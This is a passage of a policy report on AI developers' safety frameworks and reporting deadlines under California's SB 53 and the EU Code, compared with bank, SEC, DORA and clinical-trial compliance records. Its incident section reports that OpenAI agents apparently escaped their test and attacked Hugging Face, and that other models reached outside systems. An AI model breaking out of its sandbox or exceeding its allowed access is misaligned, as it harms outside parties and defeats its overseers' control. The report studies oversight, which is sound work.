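### How much the frameworks commit a company to

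Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. They compared the 12 published frameworks with 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept.

For each criterion, a company could score 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. A promise that the company "will" do something earned more than a statement that it "may consider" it. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed the results. The criteria had different weights, but each of the four areas they covered counted for a quarter of the total. For xAI, the calculation is:

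(22% + 21% + 5% + 16%) ÷ 4 = 16%

The 5% is for risk treatment, which covers the safeguards a company plans to use. xAI did as well as Google DeepMind at identifying risks but committed to doing far less about them.

Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion:

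| Area | Median | Best company | All best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 28% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 51% |

The governance figures suggest that most companies could improve quickly, because some competitor already does much of what the criteria require. Analysis and evaluation would be harder to improve because the industry has little to copy, since combining every company's best practices gives a score no higher than OpenAI's.

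Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. This matters for reporting because a company uses that definition to say which results would worry it. If a framework rules out only "severe" risk, an outsider can't tell from the next test results whether the company has kept its word.

METR's December edition shows that counting frameworks gives developers too much credit. All 12 frameworks contained something on accountability, but in the SaferAI study, seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described a position similar to an executive risk officer. METR also found that the frameworks of Cohere, NVIDIA and xAI set no timing for evaluations, so those companies' evaluations can't be judged late under them.

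The researchers scored only the written frameworks, so a company with good internal practices would score badly if its document was vague, and strong promises would earn a high score even if the company ignored them. They also gave credit for having a process on paper, regardless of its quality. For instance, a company could earn the points for a clearly defined threshold even if it set the threshold far too high.

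The ranking also depends on the evidence used. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20% for their frameworks, but AI Lab Watch, which considers more than frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The researchers disclosed this and published their reasons for every score, so readers can check for favouritism.

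The median of 18% therefore doesn't mean that companies kept 18% of their promises. The researchers describe their criteria as aspirational, and one would expect a young industry to fall short of standards that aviation developed over decades. The study is more useful as evidence that most frameworks are too vague to judge companies against. This vagueness matters more now that California law requires companies to follow their frameworks.

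### Safety reports that followed the release

In July 2023, several leading developers also agreed at the White House to publish safety reports for all major public releases more powerful than existing models. Fortune (2025) notes that xAI was not among them but later signed the Seoul commitments, which included disclosing what its models could do.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. It published a short card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and critics complained that the card contained little detail about safety tests. In August, TIME reported that 60 British politicians had accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise.

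Google's argument has some merit, since a limited trial is a sensible way to find problems. But members of the public were already using the model, and they faced the same risks whatever Google called the release. The dispute was about which event should set the reporting deadline, and the voluntary promises didn't settle this.

California's SB 53 now requires the report by the day of release, so the card would have been 22 days late if the law had covered that release. The EU Code allows up to 15 business days for the full report, so Google would have missed the 15 April deadline by one day. It would also have had to submit an interim report at the start of that period.

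xAI took longer with Grok 4, which it released in July 2025 without a safety report. Its framework had promised that it would share evaluation results, as Stelling and colleagues point out. xAI's own model card for Grok 4 carries the date 20 August, about six weeks after the release.

### California's first year

Since 1 January 2026, large developers have had to publish a framework and follow it. Kodama and Chen stress that its commitments are legally binding, so a developer can be fined for breaking one even if nobody gets hurt. This is the main change from the Seoul promise.

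At least two developers had a framework ready in time. Anthropic published what it calls a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. xAI (2025) updated its framework on 30 December, two days before SB 53 took effect, and stated that the framework complies with the law. A company's own statement is weak evidence of compliance, but the update shows that a legal deadline got xAI to finish on time after it had missed two voluntary ones.

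Anthropic now has two frameworks, and it is not obvious that California's SB 53 covers both. Stelling and colleagues assessed the older one, the Responsible Scaling Policy, because they found it more comprehensive. If SB 53 covers only the newer one, California can't enforce some of the fuller promises in the older policy. In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped the older policy's pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. SB 53 requires large developers to report major changes to their frameworks within 30 days, but it doesn't stop them from weakening their promises.

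The first public allegation of a breach came within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. On 5 February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model that OpenAI had treated as "High" in cybersecurity at launch, which it did as a precaution. Fortune (2026) reported that The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments with this release, and therefore possibly SB 53. OpenAI answered that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

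Such a dispute is hard to settle from outside. OpenAI's framework allows it to release a model at the High level once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and careful readers can disagree about whether the same safeguards are sufficient. Stelling and colleagues also consider it legally unclear what counts as violating a framework. A court could clarify this, but The Midas Project can't bring a case because the law gives private parties no right to sue over a developer's failure to comply, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Unless the Attorney General acts, the dispute will remain unresolved.

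The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had predicted this difficulty in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), which argued that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation fits this description, since it came from a watchdog and reached the public through the press.

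Employees may be the best source of information that isn't public. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing risk if they report a serious danger, and California protects all employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. These protections help only if someone notices a problem and reports it, so the lack of a public complaint is not strong evidence of compliance.

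California's Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its official reporting system in early 2026, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The office gave developers contact details to use in the meantime. Under the law's default schedule, the first summaries of risk from internal use would have been due around the end of March, and two more rounds by the end of September. Because the summaries are confidential, outsiders can't tell how many the office has received.

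Companies voluntarily publish some information about internal use. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's disclosure that its researchers used its coding tool, Codex, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex releases. Anthropic reported that its staff felt on average four times as productive with an unreleased model, Mythos Preview. These disclosures show that companies use internal models for important work, which is a reason to want the risk summaries, but don't explain how the companies assessed the risk.

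*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's choices in implementing SB 53 as important for AI governance across the United States and abroad. If California accepts very brief summaries in the first few years, developers in New York and Illinois will be able to cite that as a precedent.

### Who signed up in Europe

The European Union missed its own deadline for the final Code of Practice, publishing it on 10 July 2025, more than two months later than planned, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The duties it explains began 23 days later, whereas banks had three years between the final text of their Principles and the date for compliance. However, developers had already seen three drafts of the Code, and the Commission could not take enforcement action until a year after the duties began.

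Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole Code, as did the European companies Aleph Alpha and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the duties to evaluate models and report on them. Meta did not sign.

The list of companies that signed the Code doesn't match the list of those that kept the Seoul promise to publish a framework. Meta published a framework but refused to sign the Code, while Mistral signed the Code but never published a framework. The Code requires developers of the most capable models to give their frameworks to the AI Office. If Mistral has a capable enough model, it may have written a framework and sent it to the AI Office, where nobody else can read it. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the lack of a published framework whether a company has complied with the Code.

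Model Reports are confidential, so the public also can't tell whether a report reached the AI Office on the day the model was released, within the 15 extra business days, or later. A company's public system card may contain many of the same results, but it doesn't prove that the company met the European deadline.

Developers have described their own compliance in general terms. OpenAI published *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) on 31 July, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. In it, OpenAI said it had strengthened its approach to safety, security and transparency in line with the EU framework. The timing suggests that OpenAI took the enforcement date seriously, but a company could make the same statement whether it had done a lot of work or very little.

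The Commission used its new powers quickly, sending its first binding requests for information in late August 2026. Such requests let officials check what a developer has told them, much as a bank supervisor does by asking for the figures behind a report. A request does not mean the Commission has found that a developer broke the rules.

### How quickly developers disclosed the 2026 incidents

To report an incident within days, a developer needs to know in advance whom to tell and what to collect. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found no public framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI or xAI. OpenAI told the institute that it had internal response plans, including some for AI safety incidents, so a company without a public framework may still have been prepared.

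Z.ai, the Chinese developer also known as Zhipu AI, told the institute that it had gone further, holding a full live emergency drill in the past year and agreeing on 24-hour contacts with government agencies. This is self-reported, but a drill is better preparation than a written plan alone. Z.ai is also one of the six companies that never published a Seoul framework, so the lack of a public document is again an imperfect guide to how well a company has prepared.

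In 2026, several models reached outside systems that they were not supposed to reach. The table gives the main dates for three disclosures:

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it published an account |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | 11–13 July | 20 July | 26 August (full report) |
| Anthropic models and three outside organisations | From April | Between April and 30 July | 30 July |
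| OpenAI agent and an outside chatbot | 20 September | Between 20 and 25 September | By 25 September |

The dates in the first row come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and from Fortune's coverage of its publication. Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure in July, and the Press Trust of India reported OpenAI's account of the September incident. According to Reuters, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, raising its initial count.

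OpenAI published its full report on Hugging Face 37 days after the incident was discovered, though it had publicly acknowledged the incident earlier. A thorough investigation takes time, and outside investigators published their findings on the same day as the report. OpenAI was much quicker in September, when a public account was available within five days.

The delay before discovery is more troubling. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. The agents had also been active for longer than the table suggests. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes a "months-long breakout" before the attack. Laws that count the reporting period from when a developer learns of an incident set no deadline for a developer that remains unaware of it.

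Mondaq's guide points out that SB 53 doesn't define "discover". OpenAI might have discovered the incident when an employee first saw something strange, when Hugging Face announced the attack, or when OpenAI confirmed the link. A report would have been due in California by 4 August if OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, or by 31 July if it did so on 16 July.

It is doubtful whether California required a report. None of the three incidents is known to have killed or injured anyone, so the only part of the definition that might apply is the one covering a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The law makes an exception for tests designed to provoke that behaviour. OpenAI's agents were taking a test of their hacking skills in July, not one designed to provoke deception, so lawyers could argue either way.

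The European duty fits somewhat better because the Code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. If that duty applied to the models involved in July, OpenAI had to tell the AI Office by 25 July. The New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect.

Compliance depends mostly on when each company notified an authority, but these reports are confidential. The table therefore can't show whether a company told an authority within two days and the public after two months, or told the public without notifying any authority.

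OpenAI responded to the July incident by changing its own rules. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI also asked California in August to add stricter rules to SB 53. Two years earlier, OpenAI had opposed a stricter bill that would have required safety tests before some releases, and the governor vetoed it. The change may be sincere, but it came after an incident, as many banks' repairs did.

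### What confidential filings hide

Suppose five large developers each owed California's Office of Emergency Services three quarterly summaries by the end of September. The public could not tell whether the office had received all 15 or only nine because two developers never filed. Nor could it tell if three of those nine were nearly worthless because another developer sent only one page each time.

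Outsiders can't judge the quality of unpublished reports either. A European official who reads a full Model Report may find that the developer tested only an early version of the model, or gave it a single attempt at each task. The official can then ask for more, but customers and other developers won't learn about the weakness unless somebody publishes it. If the AI Office says nothing, they also can't tell whether it is satisfied or short of staff.

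Confidentiality protects real secrets, but the dates and number of filings reveal much less than their contents. An authority could disclose that a company filed three summaries on time without exposing any safeguards. Until this information is public, outsiders cannot calculate a compliance rate for AI developers like the one the Basel Committee published for banks.

### Does the record resemble that of the banks?

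AI developers' record resembles the banks' early record in several ways. Banks produced policies and other documents before they had automated much of the work behind them, and developers have published frameworks that commit them to little. xAI's repeated delays resemble the way banks kept pushing back their forecast dates. OpenAI rewrote its safety rules after the July incident, just as banks started some of their data projects after a crisis exposed what they lacked.

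Half of the Seoul signatories met the voluntary deadline or came close, whereas only one of 30 banks complied in full by January 2016. These figures are not comparable, because the companies only had to publish a document, while the banks had to make systems work across dozens of subsidiaries. A fairer comparison would be with the number of banks whose boards had approved a data policy by 2016, which would surely have been much higher than one.

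The legal deadlines are also too recent to show a trend. Developers have had less than a year under SB 53, and the Commission has been able to enforce the European rules only since August. At the same stage, many banks were still planning their projects. The first results suggest that companies are more likely to publish a document on time when the deadline is legal rather than voluntary, since Anthropic and xAI both had one ready before January. But these are only two companies, and both had already written frameworks they could adapt.

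The closest parallel is the period from 2013 to 2015, when banks rated themselves and supervisors had not yet confirmed the ratings. Most of the banks that expected to meet the deadline missed it. Statements by OpenAI and xAI that they comply deserve similar caution until an authority that can read their filings reports its findings.

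## How should the reporting dates be set?

A developer can meet every deadline and still leave an authority with old information. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, gives a new model, A6, to 20 engineers on 12 April, to all its researchers on 3 May and to the public on 13 September. If the law requires a report only at release, the authority first gets A6's results 19 weeks after Larkfield's researchers started to rely on the model.

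A quarterly report on the position at 30 June, which Larkfield takes four weeks to prepare, would arrive on 28 July. A deadline at the start of wide internal use would fall on 3 May. All the possible dates leave something out, and Larkfield can postpone any of them:

| Deadline | What it captures | What it misses | How a developer can postpone it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single implementation date | Whether a reporting system should exist by now | Whether the system works | Finish late, since no report is due that day |
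| Every quarter | All models in use at the cut-off | Whatever changes after the cut-off | Make a big change just after the cut-off |
| Start of a large training run | Plans, early enough to arrange outside testing | Test results, because there is no finished model | Split the training into smaller runs |
| Start of wide internal use | The months before release | Small trials and later changes | Describe the use as a trial |
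| Public release | The version that customers get | Models that stay inside the company | Delay the release, or call it a preview |
| Incident | Harm that the tests didn't predict | Dangers that haven't caused harm yet | Take a long time to decide that it was an incident |

Tying reports to model releases has the advantage that outsiders can see a release, and a developer that delays one also delays its income. But Charnock and colleagues point out that a report tied to a release can omit internal work unrelated to that model, such as research or the testing of other models. The reports would also stop if the developer stopped releasing models.

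The quarterly date is harder to move, but a developer can plan around it. If Larkfield gives A6 to all its researchers on 30 June, the authority finds out four weeks later, but if Larkfield waits until 1 July, the authority doesn't find out until 28 October, 17 weeks later.

Internal models may change continuously through further training, so there is often no obvious time to report on them. Charnock and colleagues consider a fixed schedule easier to enforce. Reports triggered by significant changes would be more informative, but the authority would have to trust the developer to notice the changes and disclose them. They therefore propose the same schedule as for benchmark scores, with a report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly.

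They leave the exact meaning of "significant" to later work. One test they discuss is whether a change undermines the developer's published safety case, its documented argument that the model is safe enough for the way it is used. A major jump in capability would then require a full report, while a quarter without significant changes might need only a short confirmation. The 90-day limit is important because the developer would still be judging its own safety case, and the limit restricts how long a wrong judgement can stay hidden.

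Incident deadlines are necessary whatever the other dates are. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) write in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm. An implementation date is also useful, because a developer needs a working record of its tests before it can report them within days. Implementation works better in stages, with a submission due at each stage, as the ECB arranged for climate risk.

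### How old a quarterly report gets

Let T be the time between two cut-off dates and L the time a developer needs to prepare a report after the cut-off. The information is L old when the report arrives. It remains the newest available until the next report arrives, T later. So:

average age = L + T/2

greatest age = L + T

For a quarterly report that takes four weeks to prepare, T is 13 weeks and L is 4 weeks:

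average age = 4 + 6.5 = 10.5 weeks

greatest age = 4 + 13 = 17 weeks

Four weeks is a realistic figure for L, since the ECB allows banks 20 working days for a regular risk report.

How much this matters depends on how fast models improve. Suppose the length of task that a developer's best model can complete doubles every four months, or about 17.4 weeks. After *a* weeks, the true value is higher than the reported one by a factor of:

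2^(a ÷ 17.4)

This gives about 1.5 for a report of average age and about 2 for the oldest. If Larkfield reports a time horizon of ten hours, the true figure is about 15 hours on an average day and almost 20 just before the next report. Other schedules compare as follows:

| Schedule | Average age | Greatest age | True value ÷ reported value, average | Same, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 4 weeks, 4 weeks to prepare | 6 weeks | 8 weeks | 1.3 | 1.4 |
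| Every 13 weeks, 1 week to prepare | 7.5 weeks | 14 weeks | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Every 13 weeks, 4 weeks to prepare | 10.5 weeks | 17 weeks | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Every 26 weeks, 4 weeks to prepare | 17 weeks | 30 weeks | 2.0 | 3.3 |

Cutting preparation time by a week reduces the average age by a week, while shortening the interval between reports by a week reduces it by only half a week. A developer that could prepare its quarterly report in one week would get two-thirds of the benefit of reporting every four weeks, with four reports a year instead of 13. Developers therefore have a good reason to keep test results in order between reports. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost of reporting on internal models to come at the start, when a developer has to list its models and set up the process.

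The calculation assumes smooth progress. In practice a developer's best model improves in jumps, so a report can be accurate for weeks and then become badly outdated in a day. Suppose Larkfield produces a stronger model every seven weeks. Even if its best model is brand new at the cut-off, the report arrives four weeks later and describes the best model for only three of the 13 weeks until the next report. If that model is already more than three weeks old at the cut-off, Larkfield has replaced it before the report arrives. Averaged over all possible cut-off dates, the newest report describes Larkfield's best model for this share of the time:

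(3² ÷ 2) ÷ 7 ÷ 13 = 5%

A quarterly report can be useful for things that change slowly, such as who may approve a release, but it is a poor way to find out what the best model can do.

Companies, by contrast, may start to report their accounts less often. In May 2026, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies that sell shares to the public, proposed letting these companies report earnings twice a year instead of quarterly, according to CHRO Association's *SEC's Proxy Overhaul Comes in Waves* (2026). If each report took four weeks to prepare, the average age of the newest figures would rise from 10.5 to 17 weeks. Investors in a water company might lose little from this delay. If an AI developer followed the same schedule and its models improved at the assumed rate, their reported capability would be half their true capability on an average day.

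### What short deadlines do to testing

A developer may need the weeks in L for testing, although the formula makes them look wasted. Kodama and Chen note that the EU Code recommends giving evaluators access to a model for at least 20 business days before release. If a law required a full report two weeks after a change in internal use, the evaluators would be only halfway through their work at the deadline. If each report required four weeks of testing, Larkfield's results would always be about four weeks old, even if it sent a new report every day.

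A developer can plan for a release by starting the tests earlier, but this is harder with internal use because researchers may want a new model as soon as it is helpful. Before Anthropic gave its staff wide access to Claude Mythos Preview, it set aside 24 hours to stress-test the model's alignment. Charnock and colleagues cite this as a concrete safety step, and it is better than no test. But a day allows only light tests, and the AI Security Institute's deepest assessments took several weeks. No reporting deadline forced Anthropic to be this quick, so a longer legal deadline would not by itself give testers more time.

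If the law instead required a full report before wide internal use, Larkfield could either keep A6 from its researchers for four weeks or run a few quick tests and report the results. Competition would push it towards the quick tests. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that their own proposal has this problem, because frequent changes could give companies a reason to rush their reports or prepare them badly.

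Time pressure also encourages vague reports. Under SB 53, California can penalise a developer for a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. An employee with two days to finish a report may therefore prefer to write "we found no unacceptable risk" than to include a table of 24 results, any of which could be wrong.

Bank supervisors gave up some speed for accuracy when they replaced their daily list of exposures with a weekly one. An authority could do the same for AI results, but the delay would matter more because models change faster than most loans.

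### Four hours to report a failure

Since 17 January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to report major failures of their computer systems in three stages. The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) gives the time limits:

- **First notice:** within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it
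- **Intermediate report:** within 72 hours of the first notice
- **Final report:** within a month of the intermediate report, or of its latest update

The 24-hour limit stops a firm from gaining time by delaying classification. The limit for the final report is weaker because every update to the intermediate report restarts the one-month period.

The first year's results suggest that firms have more trouble filing final reports than one might expect. About 15% of the major incidents notified in 2025 had no final report by 5 February 2026. A firm that noticed a failure on 31 December and used all the time allowed would have had until about 4 February to file its final report, so the usual deadline had passed for almost every 2025 incident. But some of the missing reports were not overdue, because the firms were still investigating and had updated their intermediate reports. The authorities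 plan to help national supervisors identify the overdue ones in 2026. They published no figure for late first notices, so it is unclear how well the four-hour limit worked.

The final reports that did arrive were often incomplete. Firms left the costs field blank in about 15% of cases and reported no costs in almost 40%. The European Supervisory Authorities suspect that some of the firms reporting no costs wrongly left out the time their own staff spent on the incident. About a third of the entries for money recovered were unusable, and some firms typed dates where the form asked for amounts.

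Firms also disagreed about what counts as a major incident. One company applied the criteria differently for long enough to visibly inflate the total for its part of the industry.

Many of these faults are easy to fix. The authorities ran only basic checks in the first year and accepted about 93% of submissions. They plan to introduce a system with automated checks, which could immediately reject a date entered in a money field but couldn't verify that a plausible figure is correct. Banks and payment firms had been reporting incidents under an earlier law since 2018, so AI developers, which have no such experience, might do worse in their first year.

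### Four days from a decision

The SEC's rule on cyberattacks took effect on 18 December 2023. A company must publish a notice within four business days of deciding that an attack is material, meaning important to investors. The rule sets no fixed deadline for that decision. The company only has to make it without "unreasonable delay" after discovering the attack, so it largely controls when the four days begin.

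Most of the companies that filed did so without long delays, despite this freedom. Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025), an American law firm's review of the first year, counted 26 companies that had used the mandatory form. The median time from detecting an attack to filing was 4.5 business days, and nearly half the companies filed within four. The mean was 7.88 days because a few took much longer. Those few may still have met the legal deadline, which runs from the company's decision that an attack is material. The figures leave out any company that never made that decision.

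Many companies filed before they knew much about the attack they were reporting. Bloomberg Law's *Companies Take Conservative Approach to New SEC Rules* (2024) found that early filers often hadn't yet decided whether the attack was material. Only seven of the 26 companies in Debevoise's count described a material impact in their first notice, and two more did so later. Half of the 26 amended their notices. One company blamed a foreign state for its attack and later corrected this to a criminal group.

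The SEC's staff then objected to notices with too little detail. V.F. Corporation had written that the full scope of an attack was unknown, and in January 2024 the staff asked it to describe the effects it did know about. V.F. amended its notice two weeks later but added no further material effects. In July, AT&T reported that hackers had stolen call and text records for nearly all its customers, but said it had not yet determined whether the theft was likely to affect its finances materially. The staff questioned why AT&T had used the mandatory form. They also rejected its view that an attack could be material even if the company had no material effects to describe.

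In May 2024 the SEC's staff encouraged companies to use a different, voluntary form until they knew that an attack was material. Companies responded quickly:

| Period | Mandatory notices | Voluntary notices |
|---|---|---|
| Before the staff's statement | 17 | 6 |
| From the statement to the end of 2024 | 9 | 28 |

By May 2026, 29 companies had made mandatory filings and 50 had made voluntary ones, according to ComplianceHub (2026), which summarised Debevoise's later count. Most of the attacks reported voluntarily were never found to be material. Some of this is harmless, because investors still learn about the attack and the mandatory form is still reserved for material ones. But a company that has already filed voluntarily is under less pressure to decide whether the attack was material, and the four-day limit doesn't apply until it decides.

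Companies may also have a reason to delay disclosure. *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation* describes critics' concern that early disclosure can reveal a weakness before the company has fixed it, attracting more attacks. A company might therefore distort its records of an incident so that it can disclose it later. An AI developer that has just found a way around its own safeguards would have a similar motive.

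Banks want the SEC to repeal its rule. *Petition for Rulemaking*, submitted by SIFMA, the securities industry's trade body, and other groups, argued that public notices interfere with the response to an attack and conflict with confidential reports to other authorities. In April 2026, five associations again asked the SEC to repeal the rule or at least narrow it, as Free Writings & Perspectives (2026) reports. Their members have to file these notices, so they have an interest in the outcome. Their main objection is reasonable, but it concerns publication, so it has much less force against the AI laws, under which incident reports go to an authority in confidence.

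### A short notice first

Both rules let a firm quickly report what it knows and add the rest later. A doctoral thesis, *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosures and Capital Markets* (2026), offers some evidence that this works. It found that after the SEC's rule took effect, companies' first notices became shorter and less specific, but companies were more likely to follow them up. It concluded that disclosure became faster and more informative overall. Share prices also reacted more strongly to these notices than to other disclosures of attacks, even after accounting for the severity of the attacks. That could mean that the notices contained better information or that investors found them easier to use.

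A short notice can also be false. In January 2021, before the current rule, the American bank Flagstar announced after an attack that it had "no evidence of unauthorized access to customer information". According to the SEC, Flagstar had learned the day before that the attackers had taken customers' data, and its procedures didn't make clear who had to judge whether an attack was material. Flagstar corrected the notice about two weeks later. In December 2024 it agreed to pay $3.5 million without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. A form with a "not yet known" option would make an honest first notice easier to write, but Flagstar's managers would still have needed to learn what their staff had discovered.

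Later reports need firm dates too. The SEC gives a company four business days to amend its notice once missing information becomes available. But Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) found that amendments often don't make clear when the company discovered the new information, so a reader can't check whether it met the deadline. An AI law could require every report to state when the developer first became aware of the incident, when it classified it and when it made each later finding. California could then see how long a developer took to decide that it had "discovered" an incident. If the deadline for the final report ran from the first notice and could be extended only with the authority's agreement, firms couldn't restart the period themselves, as they can under DORA.

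Staged reporting would also suit internal use. On 3 May, Larkfield could send a one-page notice stating the exact version of A6, who is using it and for what, which tests are complete, and when the others will be. The full report would follow on 31 May, after four weeks of testing. Under the quarterly rule alone, the authority would know nothing about A6 until 28 July. From the notice, officials would learn immediately that their results are for an older model, and they could ask for a few automated tests within days, though the notice would not show how capable A6 is. The 90-day limit would still apply, in case Larkfield called its researchers' use of A6 a trial and sent no notice.

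The case for staged reporting is weaker at public release, because a developer can finish testing first. To get the full results before the public starts using the model, an authority would have to remove the EU Code's allowance of 15 extra business days and accept that some releases would come three weeks later.

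## Which features of a mandate improve compliance?

A well-chosen deadline achieves little if firms can miss it without consequences. A US law gives sponsors of clinical trials a year to publish their results and allows daily fines if they don't. In the first 20 months after results started to fall due, sponsors met the deadline for only 41% of trials, and nobody paid a fine.

Lawmakers can add other features, such as inspections, outside auditors, standard forms and public lists of late firms. The evidence is best for inspections. It is patchier for the rest, and hardly any of that evidence concerns AI.

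### One year to publish trial results

If the sponsor of a clinical trial (the company, university or other body responsible for it) keeps a bad result private, doctors may go on using a drug or medical device that doesn't work. A 2007 law therefore requires sponsors of many trials to submit their results to ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register, within a year of completing the trial. Results from the first trials under the law's detailed rules were due in January 2018.

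DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, downloaded the register every month from March 2018 to September 2019 and checked every trial that was due. They left out trials with official permission to report later. By 16 September 2019 the position was:

| Outcome | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Results submitted on time | 1,722 | 40.9% |
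| Results submitted late | 964 | 22.9% |
| No results | 1,523 | 36.2% |
| All trials due | 4,209 | 100% |

The median time from completion to submission was 424 days, 59 days over the limit. Sponsors had not become more punctual since July 2018, so the delays weren't only because the rule was new.

The odds of reporting on time were almost 12 times as high for sponsors with many trials as for those with few. If a small sponsor had a 20% chance of reporting on time, a large one would have a chance of about 75%. Large sponsors can employ staff solely to track deadlines and prepare results, which may explain much of the gap.

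The legal duty itself probably helped. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that about 90% of the universities' due trials had no results on the American register in October 2020. The American law covered only four of these trials, and no British or European law required results on that register for the others. But universities differ from drug companies in many ways, and some may have published their results elsewhere, so we can't attribute the whole difference between 90% and 36% to the law.

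Newer figures look better. In April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that 29.6% of the trials most likely to fall under the law had no reported results. *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov*, by the law firm King & Spalding, points out that the agency did not disclose which years it had examined. *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial results*, by the campaign group TranspariMED, cites a lower estimate of 21.5% from an independent tracking tool.

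Both figures are below the 36.2% of 2019, but sponsors may be no more punctual than before. In September 2019 no trial in the study was more than about 20 months overdue, whereas by 2026 eight years had passed since some trials' deadlines, giving sponsors more time to report late. A fair comparison would need the share of trials reported on time, which neither newer figure measures.

### Penalties that firms expect to pay

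A penalty works by making delay cost more than compliance. Its size matters less if firms don't expect to pay it.

The FDA can fine a sponsor up to $10,000 a day until it corrects the violation, according to RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*. A sponsor 59 days late could owe $590,000. In The Transmitter's *Sponsors of clinical trials may report data late or never*, DeVito said the agency could have collected more than $4 billion in fines by early 2020.

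In practice the FDA rarely sends even a warning. In May 2026 TranspariMED counted eight warning letters and no fines. Russo (2026) reports in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* that the agency also sent letters to Duchesnay and Addex in October, and that a company has 30 days to act on such a letter before the FDA can take enforcement action. A sponsor can therefore wait for a letter, submit its results within the 30 days and probably pay no fine.

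If each of the eight earlier letters had led to a fine of $590,000, the total would be about $1,600 for each of the 3,000 trials that the FDA believed to be overdue in March 2026. Preparing a trial's results probably costs more than that.

DeVito and colleagues blamed poor compliance on the lack of enforcement. They are probably right, but their study can't prove it because no sponsor in it faced a regulator that collected fines. Companies' odds of reporting on time were three times those of universities and other non-government sponsors, although nobody was fining either group. One possible reason is that companies need the FDA's approval to sell their products and want to stay on good terms with it. If so, a reporting duty works better when the authority has other powers over the firm. The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model, while California relies on its Attorney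 General to sue for a fine.

The bank cases don't isolate the effect of penalties either, since the ECB's climate decisions also gave banks extra time and Citigroup had no comparison bank.

For AI developers, a charge for missing reports should be nearly automatic, because an official needs only a calendar to see that a report is late. It should also rise. Illinois charges $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement, which comes to $365,000 a year, or less than 0.1% of revenue for any company large enough to owe one. Suppose instead that the charge for a missing evaluation report started at $10,000 a day and doubled every 30 days:

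- after one month, the developer would owe $0.3 million
- after three months, $2.1 million
- after six months, $18.9 million

If the fine for late reporting grew with the delay, a developer with a real problem could afford to be a little late, but a long delay would soon become expensive. Smaller companies could pay a percentage of revenue instead of a fixed amount, since the same fine would hurt them more.

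The main objection to a daily charge for lateness is that firms can avoid it by sending a poor report on time. Heavy fines for poor content might make this worse, because a developer that fears them has a reason to write as little as possible. An authority could instead order the developer to supply specific missing results by a new date, and start the daily charge only if the developer missed that date.

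### Naming firms that are late

Publicly naming a firm can put pressure on it even when the authority does nothing. The FDA doesn't publicly track compliance with the trials law, so the Bennett Institute at Oxford University does. Its *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* ranks sponsors, lists each overdue trial and how many days late it is, and shows how much the government could have collected in fines.

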